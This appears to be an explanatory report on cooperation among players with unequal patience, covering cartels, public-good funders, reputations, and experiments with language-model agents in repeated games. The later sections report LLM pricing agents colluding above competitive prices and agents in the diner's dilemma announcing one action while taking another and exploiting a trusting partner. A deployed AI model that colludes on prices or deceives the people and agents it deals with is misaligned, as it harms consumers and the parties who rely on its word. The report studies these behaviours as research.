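Haag and Lagunoff (2002), in *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation*, analyze the general case, in which each member chooses one level of cooperation, from 0 to 100%, towards the whole group and in effect plays a prisoner's dilemma with every other member at that level. They ask how high the average level can be in an equilibrium where each member keeps the same level in every round.

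The pair with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 couldn't sustain full cooperation. By Haag and Lagunoff's formula, the patient player can cooperate fully while the impatient one cooperates 80% of the way (its discount factor divided by the threshold of 0.5). The patient player then gets 2.4 per round and the impatient one gets 3.4. The patient player has to be able to see the level of cooperation directly, for instance as hours worked. If the impatient player instead tossed a weighted coin in private to decide whether to cooperate, the patient player couldn't tell a permitted defection from cheating.

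Uneven patience lowers average cooperation. Two players with a patience of 0.4 can each cooperate at 60%. If one instead has a patience of 0.2 and the other 0.6, their average patience is the same, but they can cooperate at no more than about 27% and 51%, an average of 39%.

A larger group can recover some of this cooperation. If the uneven pair doubles to two members at 0.2 and two at 0.6, Haag and Lagunoff's equations give average cooperation of about 52%, and in a very large group with the same mix it approaches 60%. Each patient player now has a patient partner as well as impatient ones, so it has more to lose and cooperates more. The impatient players face a worse mix of partners than before, but they react less because they care less about future rounds. When everybody is equally patient, group size makes no difference.

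This goes against the common view, associated with the economist Mancur Olson, that large groups are worse at providing public goods. But the result depends on the model's assumptions that each new member brings the same costs and benefits as the last, and that everyone can still see what everyone does. In the pool game, by contrast, the pot is still doubled but split more ways, and the threshold for full contributions rises from 1/3 with four members to 4/9 with ten. Haag and Lagunoff also leave out plans that change over time, which could do better when members differ in patience.

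### Cartels

Firms in a cartel divide a market, and an impatient member needn't reduce their total profit. Suppose the firms sell identical products and buyers choose the cheapest. If all charge the monopoly price, any firm can undercut the others slightly, take the whole market's profit for one round, and earn nothing after that. *Bargaining in Collusive Markets* (Andersson, 2006) shows that, with two firms, a firm prefers to stay in the cartel if its market share is at least 1 − δ, where δ is its discount factor.

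The shares have to add up to 1, so n firms can all be satisfied only if their average discount factor is at least (n − 1)/n. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, prove that even when prices and shares can change over time, the firms can sustain the monopoly price if their average meets this threshold, and otherwise they compete in every round of every equilibrium.

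For example, three firms with discount factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.7, which is above 2/3. An equal split fails because the least patient firm would cheat if its share were under 60%. If it gets 60% and the middle firm gets 20%, the most patient firm has 20% left, twice the 10% it needs. Together the firms earn as much as three equally patient ones would. In the pool game, by contrast, the group accommodates the impatient member by letting it contribute less, which leaves less for everybody.

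Firms can bargain over any share above the minimum. Andersson reports that Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, applied a standard bargaining solution to two firms and got equal shares whenever both discount factors are above 1/2. Andersson found it odd that unequal firms would split the market equally, and had them make alternating offers instead, as in Rubinstein's model. When the discount factors are 0.95 and 0.9 and the more patient firm offers first, it gets about 69% of the market. With 0.9 and 0.4, it gets only 40%, because the other firm would cheat if its share were below 60%.

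Shares can also shift over time. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, derives a path on which the impatient firms start with the largest share and gradually cede it to the patient ones. Obara and Zincenko find that, in the arrangements that are best for the firms, the most patient and the most impatient firm tend to dominate in the long run. Presumably the patient firm is being compensated for the sales it gave up earlier, and the most impatient one keeps a large share because it would otherwise cheat. In Ortner (2026), *Leader-Driven Collusion*, a cartel with a leader may also raise prices gradually before it settles at the monopoly price with constant shares, as several detected cartels did.

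All of this assumes that the firms know each other's discount factors. According to *Faking patience with tacit collusion*, a moderately patient firm has a reason to pretend to be patient and then undercut its rival. This can delay or prevent collusion precisely when the rival strongly believes that the firm is patient.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested pricing agents built on the language model DeepSeek-R1, using prompts to set how far ahead each agent should maximise profit. Two patient agents priced about 22% above the competitive level, a patient and a myopic agent about 10% above it, and two myopic agents roughly at it. Less patient pairs charged less, as the theory predicts, but grim trigger predicts no collusion at all with a myopic partner. Some of the 10% may not be collusion, because buyers in their model don't all go to the cheapest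 seller, so a myopic seller's best price rises when its rival charges more. Groups of three, four and five patient agents priced 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. A patience threshold that rises with group size would fit the fall after three agents but not the rise from two to three.

### Who pays for a public good first?

Two foundations may want to fund the same public good and disagree only about when to spend. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, models two funders of one public good, each with a fixed budget. Each decides how much to spend now and how much to invest and spend on the good later. Both care about total spending at each moment, whoever pays for it.

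If two funders are equally patient, they agree on the ideal spending schedule, and it doesn't matter who pays when. If their patience differs even slightly, the model has an equilibrium in which the impatient funder pays for everything until its money runs out, and the patient one spends nothing until then. The game has other equilibria, but only this one matches what happens when the game has a distant fixed end.

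Suppose an impatient funder discounts benefits by 5% a year and a patient one by 1%, their budgets are equal, and each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. If both had to fix their plans at the start, the impatient funder would pay for the first 36 years. If they can watch each other and adjust, the impatient funder spends everything in about 24 years, because it knows the patient one will then take over. Total spending drops by 55% at the handover. At a 5% return, the patient funder's budget has more than tripled by then. With discount rates of 2% and 1.9%, the patient funder still waits about 35 years before it starts spending.

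The waiting funder is not free-riding in the usual sense. A free-rider keeps its money for itself while others pay, but in this model the money can go only to the public good, and the patient funder eventually spends all of it, with the returns. It does rely on the impatient funder to cover the early years, but the impatient funder relies on it for all the later ones, and gains by doing so. Compared with plans fixed at the start, the faster spending makes the impatient funder better off and the patient one worse off.

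The answer would change if the patient funder could quietly divert the money to private uses. The impatient funder also has to believe that the patient one will spend the money later. Trammell notes that people sometimes doubt this of slow-spending philanthropists, and that critics in the United States accuse some donors of withholding charitable money. His model shows that a funder can be sincere about waiting, but not that any particular fund is.

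Both funders would prefer a schedule without the sudden drop. Trammell proves that any outcome both prefer to the "impatient first" equilibrium can also be an equilibrium, if each funder can see the other's spending and any departure from that outcome returns them to "impatient first". A legal minimum on yearly spending, such as the 5% that American foundations must pay out, can greatly harm the patient funder. As a patient funder's share of the total money approaches zero, the fraction of its budget it would give up to avoid the minimum approaches 100%. This is because its money is most valuable to it after the others have spent theirs, and the minimum forces it to spend much of that money earlier.

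### A dominant player with several opponents

A much more patient player can often use its reputation to push a single long-lived opponent towards that opponent's minmax payoff. *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* finds that having several long-lived opponents can severely restrict this power, and sometimes remove it. The result fits an observation that market shares tend to be uneven with two firms and more equal with three or more.

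The likely reason is that opponents can reward and punish each other. Suppose a dominant firm wants to be known for starting a price war against any rival that takes more than a tenth of the market. A single rival that believes this must either accept a tenth or face a price war. With two rivals, the first may hold out even though it believes the threat, because it expects the second to undercut it as soon as it gives in. A rival's best choice then depends on the other rival as well as on the dominant firm.

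Having very many opponents changes the result. *Reputation in dynamic games* (1996) studies one large player facing a continuum of small long-lived ones, such as a government setting taxes for households that are deciding how much to invest. Under the paper's conditions, a very patient large player gets almost the best payoff it could hope for. No household is big enough for anyone to react to what it does, so each does what is best given the policy it expects. Even with many small buyers, a reputation may not help a monopolist that sells durable goods.

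### Short stays in a lasting organisation

Suppose each member of the four-person pool stays for exactly four rounds and knows it. If all four arrive and leave together, backward induction leads them to contribute nothing, and each collects 40 points over its stay. Jacques Crémer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that people with finite careers can still cooperate if the organisation continues and they retire at different times.

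Suppose one member leaves after every round and a new one replaces it, so that each member stays for four rounds. The rule is to contribute 10 in each of the first three rounds and nothing in the fourth, and if anyone breaks it, nobody contributes again. The pool then receives 30 per round, so a member gets 15 in each of its first three rounds and 25 in its last, or 70 in all. A member that holds back in any of its first three rounds gains 5 immediately, but loses 5 in each later round before its last and 15 in its last. An impatient member is most tempted to hold back in its first round, when the loss of 15 is furthest away, but even then it will contribute if its discount factor is at least about 0.47. Each member gets one round in which it benefits from the others' contributions without contributing itself.

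This cooperation depends on the organisation's horizon. If everybody knew when it would close, the final cohort would have no future reward to wait for, and cooperation would unravel backwards from there. Departures also have to be staggered, and newcomers have to learn whether anyone broke the rule before they came. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) extends the idea to a folk theorem for games in general, which requires that players live long enough and that their lives overlap for long enough.

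### Punishment by strangers

Traders in a large market may rarely meet the same partner twice, so a victim may never get the chance to retaliate. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, also from 1992, Kandori showed that other people can retaliate instead. In his model, members of a community meet in random pairs, play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and see only the results of their own games. Each cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone.

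In a community of 100, one persistent defector can cause defection to spread from partner to partner until it reaches nearly everyone in about ten rounds. The defector gets 5 from most partners at first, and later 1 from all of them. With the payoffs used here, a rough calculation suggests that deterring this requires a discount factor of about 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a fixed pair, because punishment takes longer to reach the defector.

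Getting victims to pass the punishment on is harder. A patient victim might prefer to keep cooperating to avoid speeding up the collapse. Kandori's result therefore requires that players lose enough by cooperating with a defector, so that continuing to cooperate is risky once there are defectors in the community. It also requires a finite community, and a single defection ruins cooperation for everyone.

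A visible record removes most of these problems. Suppose each player has a label that turns bad when they defect against someone in good standing, and players see their partner's label before choosing. Strangers can then defect against only the offender, and the threshold falls back to 0.5 however large the community is. Kandori proves a folk theorem for such labels. The labels have to be accurate and distinguish defecting to punish an offender from defecting to cheat an honest partner.

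### Names that outlive their owners

An owner who is about to retire has no future customers to lose. Steven Tadelis's *What's in a Name? Reputation as a Tradeable Asset* (1999) studies firms whose only asset is their name. Owners can sell the name, and customers see its record but not who owns it.

The seller in the earlier example earns 2 per round when buyers trust it and 1 when they don't, and can gain 1 in any round by cutting quality. Someone who plans to run the shop for five rounds and doesn't discount future earnings would pay up to 5 more for a trusted name than for an unknown one. A retiring owner who cuts quality in the last round gains 1 but could lose most of that premium. The owner therefore keeps quality up, as an owner who was staying would, because the sale price depends on the shop's reputation.

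Tadelis's 1999 model is mainly about owners who differ in ability. The argument about effort comes from his later paper, *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), in which owners near retirement have as strong a reason to work hard as young ones do. Both results depend on customers not noticing when a shop is sold. If they noticed, they could infer less about the new owner from the shop's record, and its name would be worth less.

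Tadelis shows that there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy good names. If there were, customers would trust those names completely, which would make them worth buying even for owners who couldn't live up to them.

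## How do language-model agents respond to the length of a game?

For most of the players so far, a theorist or an experimenter set the horizon as a number. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text, has no discount factor that a researcher can look up. In these experiments, its prompt contains the rules, the past moves and a request for the next move. Researchers can change how long the game is likely to last by rewriting one sentence of the prompt, and then see whether the model plays differently.

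### Games that may end after any round

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each of their main tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and two copies each of a Google model and an OpenAI model. Every player played every other player. Strategies that scored well per round then gained copies while the others lost them, and the new population played again, for a total of five phases. The prompt gave the chance that the game would end after each round and set the goal of maximising the total score.

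The table shows the tournaments with the newer pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

| Chance of ending after each round | Equivalent δ | Gemini's cooperation | GPT's cooperation | Gemini copies, start to end | GPT copies, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% | 2 to 16 | 2 to 0 |

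With these payoffs, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if δ is at least 1/2, so theory predicts the collapse of Gemini's cooperation in the bottom row. The experiment tested no δ between 0.25 and 0.75, so it can't show whether the change happens near 1/2. Each tournament ran only once, so a three-point gap between two models could easily be luck, though a fall from 77% to 2% could not.

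GPT-4o mini's rise to 96% cooperation probably reflects the larger share of opening rounds in short games rather than a response to the shorter horizon. When a game has a 75% chance of ending after each round, about three quarters of all rounds are opening rounds, compared with about a tenth when the chance is 10%. A model that nearly always opens with cooperation and sometimes retaliates later would cooperate in a larger share of rounds in short games without changing its strategy. GPT-4o mini did not cooperate less when cooperation no longer benefited it, and it died out by the third phase.

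Gemini was less successful than its 16 copies suggest. By the fourth phase, only Gemini and a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting were left, so both players scored 1 in almost every round. Selection favoured players that outscored the others present, and it had removed the cooperators they could exploit.

The older models in the experiment differed in the same way. When the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%.

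Payne and Alloui-Cros also collected nearly 32,000 short explanations from the models, and they argue that reasoning about the horizon affected the choices. But a model can mention the horizon and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one explanation, Gemini justified a defection by citing a 25% chance of the game ending and the need for short-term points. A 75% chance of continuing is easily enough to sustain cooperation with these payoffs, and the opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat that would have returned to cooperation if Gemini had.

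### The last of ten rounds

A known final round tests agents differently, because nothing they do in it can be rewarded or punished in later rounds. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of these were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The prompt gave the current round and the total number of rounds. The table shows some of the models' average cooperation rates across the ten-round cooperation games.

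| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | under 1% |

According to Affonso, people cooperate in the final round about 10% to 20% of the time. The experienced players in Embrey and colleagues' easy eight-round game did so only 3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the final round far more often than people do, and Gemini 3 Pro did so less often than people.

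Opus 4.6 probably cooperated in nearly every final round when its opponent had cooperated in round nine, and in very few of the others, so its 57% doesn't mean that it was undecided. All the models in this table except GPT-5 Nano played only against scripted opponents, which always cooperated, always defected, reciprocated or chose at random. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5% of the time after its opponent had defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. A player with those rates would cooperate in 57% of final rounds if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of 72 games in round nine and 41 of 72 in round ten, so the end of the game seems to have made no difference to it.

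Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour earns more against opponents like these. The best play against tit-for-tat or grim trigger over ten rounds is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which scores 32 instead of the 30 for cooperating throughout. Affonso compares this to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues describe. Scripted opponents don't anticipate the last-round defection, but two copies of Gemini 3 Pro might learn to expect it from each other and begin defecting in round nine, then round eight, as people tend to do with experience. Affonso had 16 mostly smaller models play each other, but not the nine larger ones, so the experiment can't show whether the larger models' cooperation would unravel.

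### Is last-round cooperation a value or a failure to plan?

Affonso suggests that Claude models treat cooperation as an end in itself, and notes that their explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round. He can't rule out that they simply fail to apply backward induction.

To know to defect in round ten, however, a player that wants only points just has to notice that no rounds follow, because defecting scores more in that round whatever the other player does. It needs backward induction only for the earlier rounds. If Opus 4.6 was failing to plan, it was making a simpler mistake, such as continuing to copy its partner without checking whether copying still served a purpose.

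The models' explanations of their choices are weak evidence either way. Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" about 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, but the counts include earlier rounds as well as the last, and the words a model uses to explain a choice may not reflect what caused it.

Affonso planned versions of his prompts with stated goals but didn't run them at scale. A model without a stated goal isn't making a mistake if it gives some weight to the other player's points, so experiments with different instructions are more informative. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each model to maximise its own points. They gave six models social dilemmas lasting a single round, which resemble a final round, and all except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. The defectors included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had cooperated in 32% of Affonso's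 final rounds.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Opus 4.6 play ten-round games with instructions to maximise its outcome. One was the diner's dilemma, in which people split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Opus 4.6 played it with agents running GPT-5.2 and ordered the expensive dish in every round. The diner's dilemma is also one of Affonso's ten cooperation games.

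Opus 4.6 can therefore work out how many points defection would earn and act on it. Its cooperation also can't be a value that it holds regardless of instructions. Most likely, it returns cooperation by default, but an instruction to seek points can override this. The two experiments differ in other ways, such as the opponents and the chance to make announcements, so a better test would change one sentence of the prompt at a time. If the model stopped cooperating in round ten when instructed to count the remaining rounds before choosing, its cooperation there would have come from a lapse in planning. If it stopped only when instructed to care about nothing but its own points, its cooperation would have come from a preference.

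Whatever its cause, a default of cooperating in the final round sacrifices little and may be useful. Against a cooperator, the player gets 3 points instead of 5, and only once in each relationship. Its partner then has less reason to defect early.

A model's default level of cooperation may not carry over to its successor. Across all of Affonso's cooperation games, cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50% with GPT-4o mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 57% with Gemini 3.

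### Longer memory with the same horizon

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models plan better when they can see more of the past. It varied the number of past rounds shown in the prompt from none to 80 while holding the horizon fixed. Every prompt stated a 99% chance of another round, which gives an effective horizon of 100 rounds, and asked for the highest long-run total.

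Seven open-weight models each played four games for up to 500 rounds, usually against copies of themselves. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one gets a bonus at the other's expense.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated at least 99% of the time when it could see one past round, which is all the memory grim trigger needs. As the visible history grew, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten.

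| Model and game | Two rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 93% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 38% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% |

Results varied widely across the 18 cases. In the trust game, Mistral-7B lost three points and GPT-OSS-120B lost 85. The same model can also be unaffected in one game and collapse in another.

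These losses must come from how the models use the record, not from incentives. The chance of another round was the same throughout, and an agent that sees 80 rounds could ignore 78 of them and play like an agent that sees two. Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes a retaliation, which stays in the prompt for 80 rounds and makes further defection look like the established pattern.

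They tested this in the trust game by keeping 80 rounds in the prompt but replacing the oldest 78 with forged rounds in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation rose from 7% to 97% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 10% to 84% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 3% to 36% for GPT-OSS-20B. So the low cooperation came mostly from the content of the long record, not the length of the prompt. Llama-4-Scout's cooperation reached 88% with the forged history but fell back to 12% when half the record consisted of real rounds.

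Asking models to reason before they answered often reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% of the time when it gave only its move. Among the exceptions, Gemma-3-12B contributed to the public good 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

### Does training a model to look ahead restore cooperation?

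Liu and colleagues counted words in 378,000 of the models' reasoning texts, comparing forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", with terms about risk and past patterns, such as "betray" and "consistently". With 80 rounds visible, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the total in the combinations that stayed cooperative and 34% in those that didn't.

To test whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, researchers further trained Mistral-7B on reasoning texts from the public goods game. They chose texts for their forward-looking content, regardless of the move each one led to. The effect was large when 80 rounds were visible.

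| Game | Cooperation before training | Cooperation after training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Trust game | 35% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |

The training improved cooperation in three games that it hadn't included, so the model didn't just memorise which option to choose in the public goods game. However, 98% of the training texts ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned either to plan or to end this style of reasoning with the cooperative choice. These results can't distinguish the two explanations, because a good planner would also cooperate when there is a 99% chance of another round. Lowering that chance to 10% would distinguish them, since a planner should then defect.

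### When partners remember different amounts

Liu and colleagues also paired agents that saw two past rounds with agents that saw 80. In the trust game, the long-memory agent cooperated less than its partner in all five models they tested. The gap was 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout (4% against 32%) and 10 for Mistral-7B. Part of the gap may come from the players' roles, because the trust game gives its two players different payoffs and the results list the short-memory agent as player 1 every time.

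The public goods game avoids this problem because all three players have the same payoffs. When one short-memory agent played with two long-memory agents, it contributed 33 points more than they did for GPT-OSS-20B, 22 more for Mistral-7B and 5 more for Gemma-3-12B. There was almost no difference for Llama-4-Scout and Llama-3.3-70B.

Each player starts a round with 1 point, and every point contributed gives 0.5 points to each of the three players. With GPT-OSS-20B, the short-memory agent contributed in 38% of rounds and the two long-memory agents each contributed in 5%, so it earned about 0.86 points per round and they each earned about 1.19. The short-memory agent would have done better by contributing nothing, which guarantees at least 1 point. The long-memory agents exploited it, but they still earned much less than the 1.5 points per round that everyone would have earned with full cooperation.

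These figures come from only three runs per setting, and results can vary a lot between runs. For example, three copies of GPT-OSS-20B with 80 visible rounds contributed 5% of the time in the main experiment and 21% in this one.

All the agents had the same horizon, so these results don't show a patient player exploiting an impatient one. If anything, game theory suggests that memory should have the opposite effect, since a longer record gives a player more ways to reward and punish.

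### How repetition compares with contracts

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition with several other ways to make cooperation worthwhile, using the same games as Liu and colleagues and six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without a reasoning step. Repeated games had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, and agents saw the last three rounds. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, where 0% is what they would get if all defected and 100% is what they would get if all cooperated.

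| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| A single round | 7% |
| Repetition with the same partners | 59% |
| New partners each round, with their records visible | 32% |
| The same, plus the records of their past partners | 23% |
| A mediator who can act for the players | 70% |
| A contract with payments between players | 80% |

Contracts and mediators suit players with short horizons because both work within one round. The prisoner's dilemma here paid 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator pays the cooperator 2. Each player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so even a myopic player does better by cooperating.

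A mediator can achieve much the same result by cooperating for both players if both delegate their decision to it, and defecting for a player who delegates alone. In the experiment, the models had to propose the contracts and mediators themselves and then vote on them.

Contracts produced the largest total, but the models didn't share it evenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 114% of what full cooperation would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 56% and GPT-4o 45%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, although its average is uncertain.

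Visible records of strangers' behaviour helped much less than they can in theory. In Kandori's model, accurate labels of past behaviour let strangers cooperate as easily as permanent partners. The language models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record. Cooperation fell further when the models also saw the records of a partner's past partners, which help in theory because they distinguish fair punishment from cheating.

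Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of continuing in the prisoner's dilemma from 70% to 90% and found no clear change in the effect of repetition. This doesn't mean that the models ignored the horizon, because every value tested was high enough to support cooperation. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium once the chance of continuing is at least 50%, and a player who thinks their partner is as likely as not to be a defector should still cooperate once it is at least 67%. The fall in Payne and Alloui-Cros's experiment came at a continuation chance of 25%, which is below both thresholds.

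Tewolde and colleagues simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model scored best. The achieved gain rose from 59% to 99% in repeated games but fell to 2% in single rounds. In both experiments, selection favored whatever scored best, which was defection in Payne and Alloui-Cros's shortest games and cooperation in the repeated games here.

### Promises and exploitation between different models

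Agents from different developers may also read the same message differently. Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose what to do. Afterwards, it rated how much it trusted each of the others. They ran 20 trials of each of the 126 combinations of game and group.

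In the diner's dilemma, everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. Ordering the expensive dish raises a diner's enjoyment by 5 and adds 1.2 to each person's bill, so it gives that diner a higher payoff in any round, whatever the others order. The table shows average payoffs per round when one Llama agent, which announced first, joined four agents of another kind.

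| Group | Llama agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |

These payoffs are almost exactly what would result if the four always ordered the expensive dish while Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Llama could have earned 2 per round by always ordering the expensive dish too. Shi and colleagues attribute the payoff gap to Llama acting as if the others' announcements of "cheap" were commitments, while the others treated announcements as non-binding. The gap appeared in the first round and persisted for all ten. Letting Llama announce last, after seeing all the other announcements, lowered its payoff to 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude.

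When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 played together, neither exploited the other. At first both announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, but by the fourth round both were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although everyone kept earning 2 instead of a possible 3. The high ratings reflected accurate announcements rather than good partnership.

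Agents can break their announcements without harming anyone. Groups of five Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one nearly every time, and got 2.99 each. Five GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and got 2 each.

In the settings where agents broke their word most often, their private plans had already described the deviation more than 90% of the time. A written plan may not reflect how the model actually made its choice, but these plans show that the deviations weren't sudden changes of mind after hearing the others. Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but broke 62% of them in a game where one volunteer had to accept a loss for everyone to benefit. So it would be misleading to call any of these models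 honest or dishonest in general.

Exploitation was much weaker in the other games that Shi and colleagues compared than in the diner's dilemma. The payoff gaps were at most 0.45 in the public goods game and below 0.40 in the rest. All the games lasted ten rounds, and the differences came from the models and the announcements rather than from one side planning further ahead.

### Players with different horizons

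In all five experiments, all players in a game had the same horizon. Payne and Alloui-Cros changed the chance of the game ending for every player at once. Affonso used ten rounds for everyone, as did Shi and colleagues. Liu and colleagues gave partners unequal memories but the same 99% chance of continuing. The experiments show that some models respond to a shared horizon, but not how a patient model treats an impatient one.

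Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment came closer because it paired a patient agent with a myopic one. But its prompts set the agents' goals, and the agents didn't differ in their chances of staying in the market.

Agranov and colleagues' human experiment with unequal continuation probabilities would be easy to repeat with language models, as would the prisoner's dilemma between players with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4. An experiment could show whether a patient model would offer the tributes that keep an impatient partner cooperating, and whether a patient model would pretend to be impatient to get them. The small networks that Meulemans and colleagues trained from scratch learned to extort partners with shorter horizons, but a pretrained language model might behave differently.

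The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. Cooperation changed so much between versions in Affonso's data that these models' cooperation rates are a poor guide to those of their successors.

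## What happens when an agent's horizon differs from its principal's?

Most of the players discussed so far kept what they earned. A hotel manager or an AI assistant, however, is an agent who often chooses on behalf of someone else, whom economists call the principal. The agent and the principal may weigh the future differently, and an agent with several principals can't match all of their discount factors if those differ.

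### One agent, two principals

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a hotel and have one agent run it. The hotel earns each of them $3 million a year. In any year the agent can instead expand it, which costs each owner $1 million that year and earns each $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The agent tries to maximize the sum of their discounted payoffs.

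If the agent expands the hotel after k years, Alice's total in millions is 9 + 2·(2/3)ᵏ and Bob's is 4.5 − 2.5·(1/3)ᵏ. If the hotel never expands, Alice gets 9 million and Bob gets 4.5 million.

| When the agent expands | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14 |
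| Never | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice wants to expand immediately, while Bob would prefer never to. An agent with Alice's patience would therefore expand immediately, leaving Bob with a payoff of 2 instead of the 4.5 he would get if they never expanded. Waiting one year raises Bob's payoff by 1.67 and lowers Alice's by 0.67, and waiting a second year raises his by another 0.56 and lowers hers by another 0.44. A third year would raise his by only 0.19 and lower hers by 0.30, so the agent should expand after two years.

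Adding up discounted totals favours Alice, because a steady 3 a year counts as 9 for her and 4.5 for the other owner. If the agent added normalised payoffs instead, which value a steady 3 at 3 for both owners, it would do best to wait three years. Someone has to choose how to compare the two owners' payoffs before the agent can work out the best plan.

### Why the best plan needs a counter

The hotel looks the same in every year before the expansion. An agent that considers only the hotel's current state must therefore treat every such year alike, so without randomizing it either expands at once or never does. It can do a little better by expanding with probability 1/4 each year, which gives an expected total of about 13.67. No other fixed probability gives more than about 13.68. The agent can reach 14.11 only by counting the years.

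However many principals there are, some optimal plan depends only on the current state and the number of rounds played so far. In the long run, this plan matches the preferences of the most patient principal, because the other principals' stakes shrink faster. The paper's algorithm finds the long-run plan, then works backwards through the early rounds to find where departing from it raises the total payoff.

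This is quick to compute unless two discount factors are almost equal. In one of the paper's examples, the algorithm has to examine 762 rounds when the discount factors are about 0.526 and 0.524, and about 120,000 rounds when they are 0.50251 and 0.50249. An agent without a counter is simpler, but deciding whether any such agent can reach a given total is NP-hard, even with two principals who receive identical rewards.

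### The agent that plans afresh every year

Suppose the agent ignores its earlier plans and recalculates the best plan each January. In the first year it decides to wait two years and then expand. A year later the hotel is unchanged, and Alice and Bob discount the future from the new date just as they did from the old one, so the agent again decides to wait two years. It never expands, and the total is 13.5, less than if it had expanded after any delay of a year or more.

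*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives a harsher example. An agent can work, which earns 0.3 a day at a discount factor of 0.9, or play, which earns 0.5 a day at a discount factor of 0.5. Working forever is worth 3.00, and playing for one day and then working forever is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. It makes the same choice every day, so it plays forever, which is worth 1.00, the worst of the plans Pitis compares.

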